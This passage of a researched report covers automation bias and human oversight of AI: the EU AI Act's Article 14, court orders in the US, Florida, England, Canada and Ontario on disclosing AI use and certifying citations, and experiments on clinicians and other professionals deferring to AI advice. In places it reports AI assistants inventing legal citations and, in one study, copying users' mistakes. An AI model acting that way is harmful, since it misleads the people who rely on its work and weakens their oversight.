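The most unusual part of Article 14 is its clause on automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier believe is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why it names only this one. The European Parliament had earlier referred to experiments showing that people come to trust AI over their own judgement, and had called for training and safer design to counter this. The final preamble does not mention the experiments.

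Their main criticism is that awareness doesn't address the causes of automation bias well. Psychologists mostly treat the bias as a problem of attention, which depends on things like tiredness, workload, task difficulty and how the screen presents information. A reviewer who knows about the bias can still have too many files to review. Experiments on the subject give a better idea of what does help.

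They also argue that the Act assigns the duty badly. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and the working environment. But only the provider's article mentions the bias, and a provider might read it as a duty to put a notice in the manual.

A more demanding interpretation rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1). On this reading, the provider must take measures that make overseers more likely to catch errors, and it is not enough that a person is present and has read a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier favour this view, despite their criticism of the drafting. They argue that the requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to assess whether the measures worked. They also think it plausible that Article 26(2) obliges deployers to deal with the causes they control.

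A provider could reasonably reply that it has done what the law requires if it has enabled people to do all five things listed in the fourth paragraph. That paragraph sets out how to implement the first, and it requires only that people be enabled to do these things, as appropriate and proportionate.

The demanding interpretation is more convincing for the parts of the system that the provider designs. If tests show that recruiters ignore a grey warning at the bottom of the screen, the provider can hardly call the warning effective. The interpretation is less convincing if it makes the provider responsible for a bank giving its reviewer too many files. A regulator would have to address that under Article 26(2), which does not use the word "effective".

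Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers adopting stronger measures might push reviewers to distrust the software too much, for example by displaying doubts about every result. The provider would look compliant, but the deployer and the people affected would be harmed when reviewers rejected good recommendations. The Act does not mention a bias toward distrust.

### How a regulator could prove it

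A breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, but automation bias is difficult to prove. One wrong approval is weak evidence of it, because careful people make mistakes too. A run of approvals is also ambiguous. If a tool is wrong in one case out of twenty, there is a better than one in three chance that twenty outputs in a row contain no errors, so a reviewer who approved all twenty may have been right every time.

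It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring tool's provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed the provider's target, though with numbers this small, one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal. But EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios, and the reviewer has to protect the candidates' legal rights, whatever the provider's target.

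They conclude that for now a regulator would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings that reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions. A log that records only what the software did would therefore be of little use. Proof of compliance with the AI Act would not settle the data protection question, because in their view a decision can still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR when provider and deployer have met both oversight duties.

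### Standards and guidelines still to come

Technical standards could make "effective" more concrete. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want the oversight standard to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes as the evidence does. They suggest that the best method might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little willingness to pay for this and offer an expert-approved checklist as a cheaper alternative.

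Germany's standards body, DIN, published a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on August 7, 2026 and invited comments until October 7, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft may move quickly because the European standards organizations agreed in October 2025 that drafts in this programme could be published after a positive vote at the comment stage, without the usual second vote, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

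The draft is unlikely to settle how much time a reviewer needs. DIN describes it as a cross-sector standard primarily for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which mostly means providers. Such a standard could require a screen that shows the reasons for a score, but it could hardly specify how many loan files a bank employee should handle in a day.

Commission guidelines would be a better place to say that "necessary support" includes enough time to examine each case. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26 as well as Article 14, though it sets no deadline. The Commission's own definition of review for published text would be a good starting point.

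## Court orders on disclosing and certifying AI use

The EU's oversight duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but American judges have imposed their own since 2023. A judge can do so through a standing order, which gives instructions to everyone who files papers in that judge's cases. A certification order is a court rule or order that requires filers to disclose whether they used AI, confirm that they checked its output, or both.

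Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued the first standing order on AI in court filings in 2023. By November 2025 hundreds of state and federal judges had issued orders, rules or other guidance, according to National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). By May 2026 the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) was tracking more than 550 orders, local rules and decisions in state and federal courts, and was adding 10 to 15 decisions on AI misuse a week. In June the firm's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, listed 145 entries that required disclosure or verification, 357 that suggested caution and 5 that prohibited AI. The entries include rulings in single cases, and one entry can fall into several categories, so these figures don't count judges, but they do show that bans are rare.

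### The duty that already existed

Federal filers had a duty to check their work long before chatbots. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the relevant part of Rule 11. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies four things, to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief" and after a reasonable inquiry:

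- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay
- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation
- its denials of fact have a reasonable basis

The rule also binds people without lawyers. On this view, a separate AI certificate is redundant because the signature already certifies that someone looked into the law.

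Rule 11 has a gap, though, because it concerns legal arguments rather than citations, and a brief can state the law correctly while citing cases that don't exist. Williams stressed this in *Withers*, but Judge Aycock gave her no credit for it, so the gap has not helped lawyers much in practice. Still, the rule doesn't expressly require lawyers to open each cited case, and a lawyer like Cooper, who read the *Lexos* briefs in full, might honestly have thought his inquiry was reasonable.

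### From reminders to bans

The mildest orders add nothing to these duties. Under *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Judge Iain Johnston's standing order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, anyone using AI "must comply with Rule 11(b) and Rule 26(g)"; Rule 26(g) covers requests for evidence. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo in Texas reminds filers that whoever signs a filing "remains fully responsible for its content", according to *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (Martinson, 2025). The Illinois Supreme Court went further, with a policy that "disclosure of AI use should not be required in a pleading", quoted by Denning in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*.

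Other judges require filers to disclose AI use. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes, also in the Northern District of Illinois, adopted an early order of this type in May 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Judicial Order Related to Lawyer Use of Generative AI* reports that filers had to disclose "that AI was used and the specific AI tool". Yeary, a defence lawyer who collected many of these orders for a blog on drug and device litigation, describes a local rule in the Northern District of Texas that requires the disclosure on the brief's first page under a set heading. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in California also wants filers to keep records of AI-drafted text in case he asks for them.

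Many judges require filers to certify that a person checked any AI output, and often to disclose that they used AI. *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, from Chief Judge Scott Palk of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, requires filers to name the tool and certify that they "checked the accuracy of any portion of the document drafted by generative AI". The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California adopted similar requirements in General Order 210, which took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers all pleadings, motions and other papers. The court's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) announced an accompanying disclosure and certification form, CSD 5013. A standard form should make it easier to count how many filers comply.

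A few judges specify which sources must be used to check AI-drafted text. Judge Olvera, in the Southern District of Texas, requires a certificate that AI-drafted language will be checked "using print reporters or traditional legal databases, by a person". The county court in Gray County, Texas, requires a lawyer licensed in the state to check it using "traditional (non-AI) legal sources". Denning notes that the Gray County rule applies to people representing themselves. They would have to hire a Texas lawyer to check the text, so for most of them the rule amounts to a ban on using AI.

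Judges Newman and Boyko in Ohio ban the use of AI in preparing any filing, except for search tools and similar software, and the penalties they list include "striking the pleading from the record". The Western District of North Carolina requires filers to certify that they did no research with AI, except for AI built into traditional research tools, and that a lawyer or paralegal checked every statement and citation. The second requirement may be more useful, because it applies regardless of what the filer says about AI.

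Any order that depends on AI use has to define it, and the definitions differ. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that AI has helped rank search results on Westlaw and Lexis for decades. A lawyer ordered to disclose any "use of AI" may therefore be using it unknowingly. The federal order from Florida exempts the "traditional use" of those databases and of search engines like Google. But search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the links, and a filer who copies a case from that answer might think the exemption applies. The order tells anyone in doubt to disclose.

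### Whether the new orders are needed

In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the accuracy of all the text it produced. Many lawyers replied that they were already responsible for accuracy, while others wanted the rule to go further. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024.

Fuentes changed his mind at about the same time. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that he withdrew his order almost a year after issuing it and told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting that it was slightly burdensome and no longer necessary. The word "slightly" suggests that the burden alone did not decide the matter, but he had no reason to impose even a slight burden if he thought the order was unnecessary.

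*AI Certification* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, is a longer copy of Johnston's order. It refers readers to an article in whose title Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown ask whether disclosure and certification are really necessary. Some legal scholars have also worried that AI orders would discourage lawyers, and people who cannot afford a lawyer, from using a helpful tool.

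Supporters can point out that lawyers can easily sign off on a general duty without thinking. An order that explicitly mentions invented cases makes it much harder for a lawyer like Seth to say that he didn't understand the risk. It also forces someone to ask about AI early. In the litigation over the MyPillow chief executive Mike Lindell, a Colorado federal judge noted that one of Lindell's lawyers admitted using AI only when she asked. A lawyer who has to certify how a co-counsel drafted a brief also has a reason to ask. Such a requirement might have led Ridgeway and McClinton to discover that their co-counsel in *Withers* had used AI, which they did not know.

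The Fifth Circuit was still complaining about invented citations in February 2026, about 20 months after it chose to rely on lawyers' existing duties. This is some evidence that those duties are not enough, but it isn't evidence that the rule the court abandoned would have worked, because a lawyer who ignores one certification requirement may also ignore a second.

### Florida's rule on the citations themselves

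Florida began with local AI orders. The Eleventh Judicial Circuit, which covers Miami-Dade County, introduced Administrative Order 26-04 on January 15, 2026. Benjamin, a county judge there, quotes the order in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*. Filers who used generative AI had to disclose it and certify that their facts, authorities and citations "have been independently reviewed and verified for accuracy". Benjamin's rule of thumb is that filers should disclose a tool that creates new content, but not one that only checks or reformats existing text. The order therefore covered Lexis+ AI but not an ordinary Lexis search.

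On May 28, 2026, the Florida Supreme Court decided that orders on AI use from the state's circuits, though reasonable, had created a patchwork of obligations. It amended Florida court Rule 2.515 so that everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The court's *In re* (2026), case SC2026-0673, lists sanctions up to contempt and dismissal of the case. Starting June 15, when the amended rule took effect, a companion administrative order, AOSC26-12, barred Florida's state courts from requiring their own disclosures or certificates about AI, though they may still warn people about it.

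The new rule doesn't mention AI, so nobody has to decide whether a tool counts as AI, and a lawyer has no reason to hide using one. It also closes the gap in Rule 11, because a correct statement of law no longer excuses citing a fake case. The signer vouches for the "good grounds" of a filing only to the best of their knowledge, but vouches for its citations without that limit. A lawyer who checked carefully and was misled by a faulty database would still have made a false representation, though the court could decide not to punish it.

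The meaning of "accurately cited" is less clear. If a brief gives the right name, volume and page for a real decision that held the opposite of what the brief claims, the citation is accurate in a narrow sense. A court could reasonably read the phrase to cover what the case says as well, but the opinion's explanation of the amendment focuses mainly on fabricated authorities. The clause may therefore not cover citations to real cases that don't support the brief's claims.

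The state order does not bind federal courts in Florida. The day before that order, a federal judge in Orlando imposed one of the most demanding certificates in a single case. Every filing in that case must include one of two texts, word for word and under penalty of perjury. The version for filers who used AI describes how they used it and includes the words "I personally read every case". Having someone else draft the filing is no defence. The judge gave the parties ten days to withdraw earlier filings or certify that they had either not used AI or reviewed every authority.

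The version for filers who did not use AI is weaker because they acknowledge an obligation to read each case but don't certify that they did. This gives a careless lawyer a reason to choose the wrong form. It is also easier to sign for a local lawyer who assumes that co-counsel works without AI, although the phrase "after diligent inquiry" should at least lead that lawyer to ask co-counsel about it.

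### The free speech objection in Colorado

Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado requires every filing to carry a statement about the "use, or non-use" of generative AI, signed by everyone who helped to draft it. The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* argued that this certification order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, intruded on work product (the preparatory material that litigants can normally keep private), and amounted to legislating from the bench.

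The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) reports that Wang rejected all of this in April 2026 as "without merit". The blog's fuller reasoning is that courts already make filers state how many words a brief contains, or who paid for a brief by an outside group, and these requirements generally don't face First Amendment scrutiny.

That seems right for a bare statement about AI use. The privacy objection would be stronger against an order like Kang's, which requires records of every prompt a lawyer entered, because prompts can reveal a good deal about strategy. Seth, for example, asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and decide the case for his client.

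### Evidence rather than argument in England and Wales

English lawyers have a duty close to the one that Olvera makes filers certify, but they don't have to certify that they have met it. In June 2025, the High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has since considered whether lawyers need new rules. The terms of reference in its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) cover both pleadings and witness statements. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that the council's working group proposed requiring no AI declaration for a document that bears the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. For witness statements at trial, however, lawyers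 would have to declare that they had not used AI. Reed Smith's *AI believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* reports that by June 30, 2026 the consultation had shown a strong consensus that existing duties were enough for pleadings and written arguments.

The Civil Justice Council's final report, published at the end of October, recommended that witnesses and experts declare AI use to the court (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). It proposed doing this through a practice direction, which is a binding supplement to the court rules (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, 2026). These are still recommendations, but a judge has already told expert witnesses to be open about AI, in line with the report (So, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about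 AI use*, 2026).

An order in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, makes the same distinction. It exempts pleadings and other advocacy from disclosure but requires parties to disclose, generally 90 days before trial, that they used AI to generate or alter evidence. The distinction makes sense because anyone can look up a cited case, but the court may depend on the witness or lawyer to reveal what the witness remembered before a chatbot reworded it. Hiring and credit decisions are more like evidence than citations in this respect, so disclosure is more valuable for them than for briefs.

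### Canada and the filers who did not disclose

The best evidence on whether people comply comes from the Federal Court of Canada, which hears immigration cases and other disputes under federal law. Since late 2023 it has required parties to declare AI-generated content in documents they prepare for litigation. The Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) calls for the declaration in the document's first paragraph and describes it as "only intended to notify the Court and parties". Parties do not have to certify that anyone checked the content. The Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still directs litigants to the 2024 notice.

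Hardly anyone complied with the requirement to declare AI use. CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* quotes Chief Justice Paul Crampton as saying that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared it. If AI had contributed to only 5% of the filings, about 1,400 should have carried a declaration, and fewer than one in 300 of those did. The real rate of AI use is unknown, but Crampton noticed that more than half the room raised a hand when conference speakers asked who was using AI.

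Ignorance of the rule probably explains some of the non-disclosure. Judges made a video to publicize the rule, and the court promised in its 2024 notice not to draw negative conclusions from a declaration. Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* still describes compliance as almost non-existent.

The court's promise also can't stop opponents from using a disclosure against a lawyer, and a lawyer who expects this has a reason not to disclose. Crampton wanted declarations so that opponents would examine the citations more carefully, and opponents need not be lenient about what they find. Yeary advises lawyers to read the other side's certifications closely and calls them "litigation tools" that can lead to a motion for sanctions.

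In June 2025, an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to personally pay only $100 for failing to declare AI use. *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) reports that the court discovered the AI use through two fake citations. The disclosure rule had failed in the kind of case it was meant for, and the court had to find the fakes without a declaration to alert it. Chief Justice Crampton threatened higher costs and contempt proceedings shortly before retiring that October.

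The usefulness of a disclosure order depends on how many filers comply. Suppose that AI helped to draft 300 of 1,000 briefs, and that 30 of those 300 cite an invented case. If every filer who used AI disclosed it, a judge could find all 30 by checking 300 briefs instead of 1,000. If only 1% of them did, a judge who checked the three declared briefs would probably find none of the 30. Even full compliance becomes less useful as AI use spreads. If 900 of the 1,000 briefs carried a declaration, the judge could skip only 100.

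Ontario's courts chose a different rule, closer to Florida's. Since December 2024, the province's civil procedure rules have required whoever signs a factum, the written argument in a Canadian case, to certify that they are satisfied that every authority in it is authentic. The rule presumes that a decision is authentic if it appears on a court or government website, on the free legal database CanLII, or with a commercial publisher of court decisions. The certification covers only whether the authority is genuine, so a real decision that says the opposite of what the factum claims would pass. Canada's federal Human Rights Tribunal urges parties to "rely exclusively on authoritative sources", according to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Guidelines Regarding Trial Lawyers' Use of AI* (2026).

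### Signed certificates and false citations

Every lawyer who signs a federal brief makes the general certification in Rule 11, so the lawyers sanctioned in federal court over AI citations had certified their briefs without checking the citations. According to UNC Law Library, lawyers account for about 40% of the 1,058 American cases recorded by June 2026, or roughly 420, although some of those were in state courts with their own rules.

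Much less is known about certificates that mention AI. Users can filter Ropes & Gray's tracker for penalties on lawyers (159 entries) and on parties (108), but it has no category for filers who had certified that they checked AI output. A researcher would have to read the filings to find out how often such certificates are false.

*Mata* gives a reason to expect that some lawyers will sign these certificates without reading the cases. The threat of perjury did not make LoDuca read them, so a certificate might not have either. It would have made him easier to punish, because a lawyer who certifies "I personally read every case" can't later claim he misunderstood whose job it was.

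There seems to be no controlled study of whether any of these orders reduces false citations, but conditions in American federal courts are close to those of an experiment. Districts generally assign cases to judges at random, and judges in the same district often have different rules. In the Northern District of Illinois, for example, Judge Johnston adds nothing to existing duties, while Judge Coleman bans the use of AI to draft memoranda. A researcher could draw a random sample of briefs from each judge's cases and look up every citation.

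Counting sanctions would be a misleading way to measure the effect of these orders, since a judge who cares enough to issue one may also look harder for fake citations. Even a study without this problem might understate the effect, because a lawyer who learns to check citations for one judge may do so for others.

### Who checked what, and against which source

Unlike a disclosure, which only identifies a tool, a certificate asserts that a check took place. Verifying that claim would require knowing who did the check, what they looked at and where. The orders differ a good deal on these details.

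| Order or rule | Who checks | What they check | Against which source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes, Illinois (withdrawn) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Palk, Oklahoma | The lawyer, or a party without one | AI-drafted portions, including citations | Not stated |
| Wang, Colorado | "The filer or another human" | AI-drafted language, and whether cases are real | Not stated |
| Miami-Dade order (superseded) | Not stated | Facts, authorities and citations | Not stated |
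| Federal order in Orlando | The signer | Every case, if the filer used AI | Not stated |
| Olvera, Texas | "A person" | AI-drafted language | Print reporters or traditional databases |
| Gray County, Texas | A lawyer licensed in Texas | AI-generated language, citations and analysis | Non-AI legal sources |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Not stated, but the signer answers for it | Whether authorities exist and are accurately cited | Not stated |
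| Ontario | The signer must be satisfied | Whether authorities are authentic | Not fixed, but official and established publishers count |

Wang's order requires a signature from everyone who helped draft a filing, so Reeves would have had to account for his ChatGPT citations in *Johnson* before Cranford filed them. But the order also lets each signer certify that "another human" did the review, without naming that person. Five lawyers like those in *Lexos* could all sign, each honestly believing that one of the others had done the review.

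The Orlando order avoids this by making the signer read the cases personally, but it doesn't specify where the text has to come from. In *Mata*, the lawyers had what looked like the text of *Varghese*, produced by ChatGPT. A lawyer who read only that could truthfully certify having read the case. Olvera's wording would rule this out, provided that "traditional legal databases" excludes the AI assistants that the databases' publishers now sell.

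Another weakness of Olvera's certificate is that parties file it at the start of the case, when they can only promise that someone will check whatever AI drafts later. By the time they file a brief, perhaps a year afterwards and on a tight deadline, the lawyer who made the promise may have forgotten it or left the firm.

Judge Cronan in New York comes closest to requiring the missing details. In his court, a filer who used AI must certify that they personally reviewed the filing for accuracy and provide a statement "describing in detail the steps taken to verify" its authorities and factual claims. A lawyer in Cooper's position would have had to write that he read the brief but looked nothing up, and would probably have noticed the problem while writing this. A dishonest lawyer could still invent the steps, but a claim to have opened eleven named cases on Westlaw on a particular afternoon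 is easier to disprove than a general claim to have verified the filing, especially if the judge can ask for the search history.

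## What a reviewer must know

Few certification orders require that the person who checks a citation be able to do it well. Gray County, Texas, requires a licensed lawyer, but a license may not be enough, since all five people who signed the *Lexos* briefs were lawyers.

A licence covers only part of what a reviewer needs. A reviewer must understand the field, such as patent law or lending (subject knowledge), know how the software fails (tool knowledge), and know how to find errors in a particular kind of output (checking skill).

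One citation from *Lexos* shows how a person can have subject knowledge but lack tool knowledge or checking skill. The brief cited *Liquid Dynamics*, a real decision, to support admitting expert evidence, although the ruling had gone the other way. An experienced patent lawyer who opened the decision would quickly see the problem. But a lawyer with too little tool knowledge, who thinks AI errors are always nonexistent cases, would stop worrying on finding that *Liquid Dynamics* is real. And a lawyer with too little checking skill, who looks up only what seems odd, as Cooper did, would never open the decision, because nothing about the citation looks odd.

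### How far expertise protects

In the best-known experiment on automation bias among experts, published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

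*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even this group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The AI's suggestions were all correct at first and then wrong 30% of the time, which is an unusually hard test, so the figures are weak evidence of how often radiologists are misled in practice.

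Later studies are smaller, and most report less automation bias in experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable only 7 of 30 times, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 19 of 30 times in both conditions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that those further along in training were much less susceptible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a frequency of automation bias of only about 7% in a pathology experiment.

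Subject knowledge therefore protects reviewers, but probably less in a law office than in a radiology department. A radiologist can see from the scan that the AI is wrong. A lawyer can't tell from a brief alone whether an unfamiliar case exists, even after thirty years of practice. Legal expertise starts to help once the lawyer reads the decision itself.

### Knowing that a tool is biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied hiring and lending decisions. It announced the study in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), and Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in full in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked each to choose between applicants in 12 pairs.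 The applicants were real people who had earlier added numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay, so they could pay each professional according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

Some professionals decided alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

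This did not change how far people followed the advice. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic model discriminated against them. But even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. People also overrode the fair model, partly to suit their own preferences.

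The payment scheme, however, gave participants a financial reason to follow the generic model whatever they thought of its fairness, because it predicted performance better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%). They knew about the flaw, but nobody had told them to treat discrimination as an error to correct. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. Knowing how a tool works seems to be of little use to reviewers who have no instructions on what to do with that knowledge.

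The interviewees also complained that they rarely learn whether an AI-supported decision turned out well. Even with feedback, reviewers may not learn enough from experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not told participants whether the system had been validated, and they suspect that participants assumed it had.

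### What AI training did not prevent

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of trained reviewers, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Roughly 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

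Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points overall and about 18 points for the top diagnosis alone. These averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But the trial does show that a serious weakness remained after 20 hours of instruction, which is far more than most lawyers will spend on the subject.

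*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested how a lesson in prompting affected 60 people who used an AI assistant to rank items for survival scenarios. Before and after the lesson, participants made their own ranking, consulted the assistant and then decided. The assistant tended to copy the user's mistakes. After the lesson it did so less and its advice improved, but errors still carried over. The lesson improved people's prompts, but a reviewer who receives a finished brief or a credit score does not write the prompt.

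At the University of Wollongong in Australia, the lecturer Armin Alimardani encouraged a law class to use AI in an assignment and gave them practical exercises in verifying its output. Of the 72 students, 28 let him study their work. He reports in LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI* that wholly fabricated sources were rare, but several students cited real sources for claims that those sources did not contain. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source's figure was for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

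Alimardani suggests that students started out cautious and grew overconfident as they read fluent, mostly accurate text, a change he calls "verification drift". This is plausible, but he had no untrained class for comparison and did not measure confidence over time. His own experience is more telling, because he missed several of these errors when he first read the assignments and found them only when he compared each claim with its source.

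### Warnings, explanations and sources

An on-screen warning is cheaper than training, but it doesn't seem to work. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the familiar disclaimer failed in clinical decision-making. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). One likely reason is that a general warning appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones to check.

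Signals tied to a particular answer are more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the wording. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, recommends confidence scores. But a score helps only if it is lower when the output is wrong, and models that fill gaps in their information with guesses are poorly suited to rating their own citations.

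An AI's explanations can make a reviewer more likely to accept its wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong, unless the explanation contradicted itself. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations based on the images did not significantly reduce that loss.

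*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) shows that people can rely on wrong AI answers even when they are given sources to check. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

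On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the AI's wrong answers were more persuasive when a source seemed to support them. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

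The counts are small, and Chanda and colleagues could not randomly assign which sources seemed convincing. Physicians who already found the AI's answer plausible may have judged its sources generously. Even so, these physicians were specialists who had the sources on screen and were explicitly told to judge whether the sources supported the answer separately from whether the answer was correct. A reviewer has to open the source and also notice when a passage on the right topic doesn't establish the point.

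### Deciding before seeing the output

The best-supported change is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China, 80 of whom worked without AI as a benchmark. The others chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, half of which came with misleading AI advice. In one, the misleading advice described a pupil as disengaged for rarely speaking in class, though the pupil took notes and finished the work.

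Trainees who recorded their own answer before seeing misleading advice were much less likely to copy it in full (an odds ratio of 0.40). If half of the other group's answers had copied the advice, about 29% would have done so among those who decided first. They were also more likely to choose the right plan and reason. With good advice they did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yan rightly does not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that deciding first has no downside.

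Physicians too seem to be influenced by when they see an AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that they deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a judgment. But *From Tool to Teammate* found no overall advantage in waiting. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. The group that saw it first scored about nine points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

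The quality of the advice probably explains much of the conflict. The AI in that trial scored 87% alone, so deferring to it usually paid off, while half of Yan's recommendations were wrong by design. Suppose that deciding first raises accuracy by 15 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 2 points when the advice is right. It then improves average accuracy only if more than about 12% of outputs are wrong:

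15 × share wrong > 2 × share right

A lower threshold makes sense where accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a good one, as with a false arrest. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that, according to some studies, making people think first can worsen automation bias, so an employer should test the procedure on its own reviewers before relying on it.

Lawyers can adapt the idea to citations. Before reading how the brief describes *Liquid Dynamics*, the reviewer would open the decision and write down what the court held on expert evidence, so that the comparison starts from the source instead of the AI's account of it. Nobody seems to have tested this version, but it targets the error many of the physicians made.

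### What a training duty would add for lawyers

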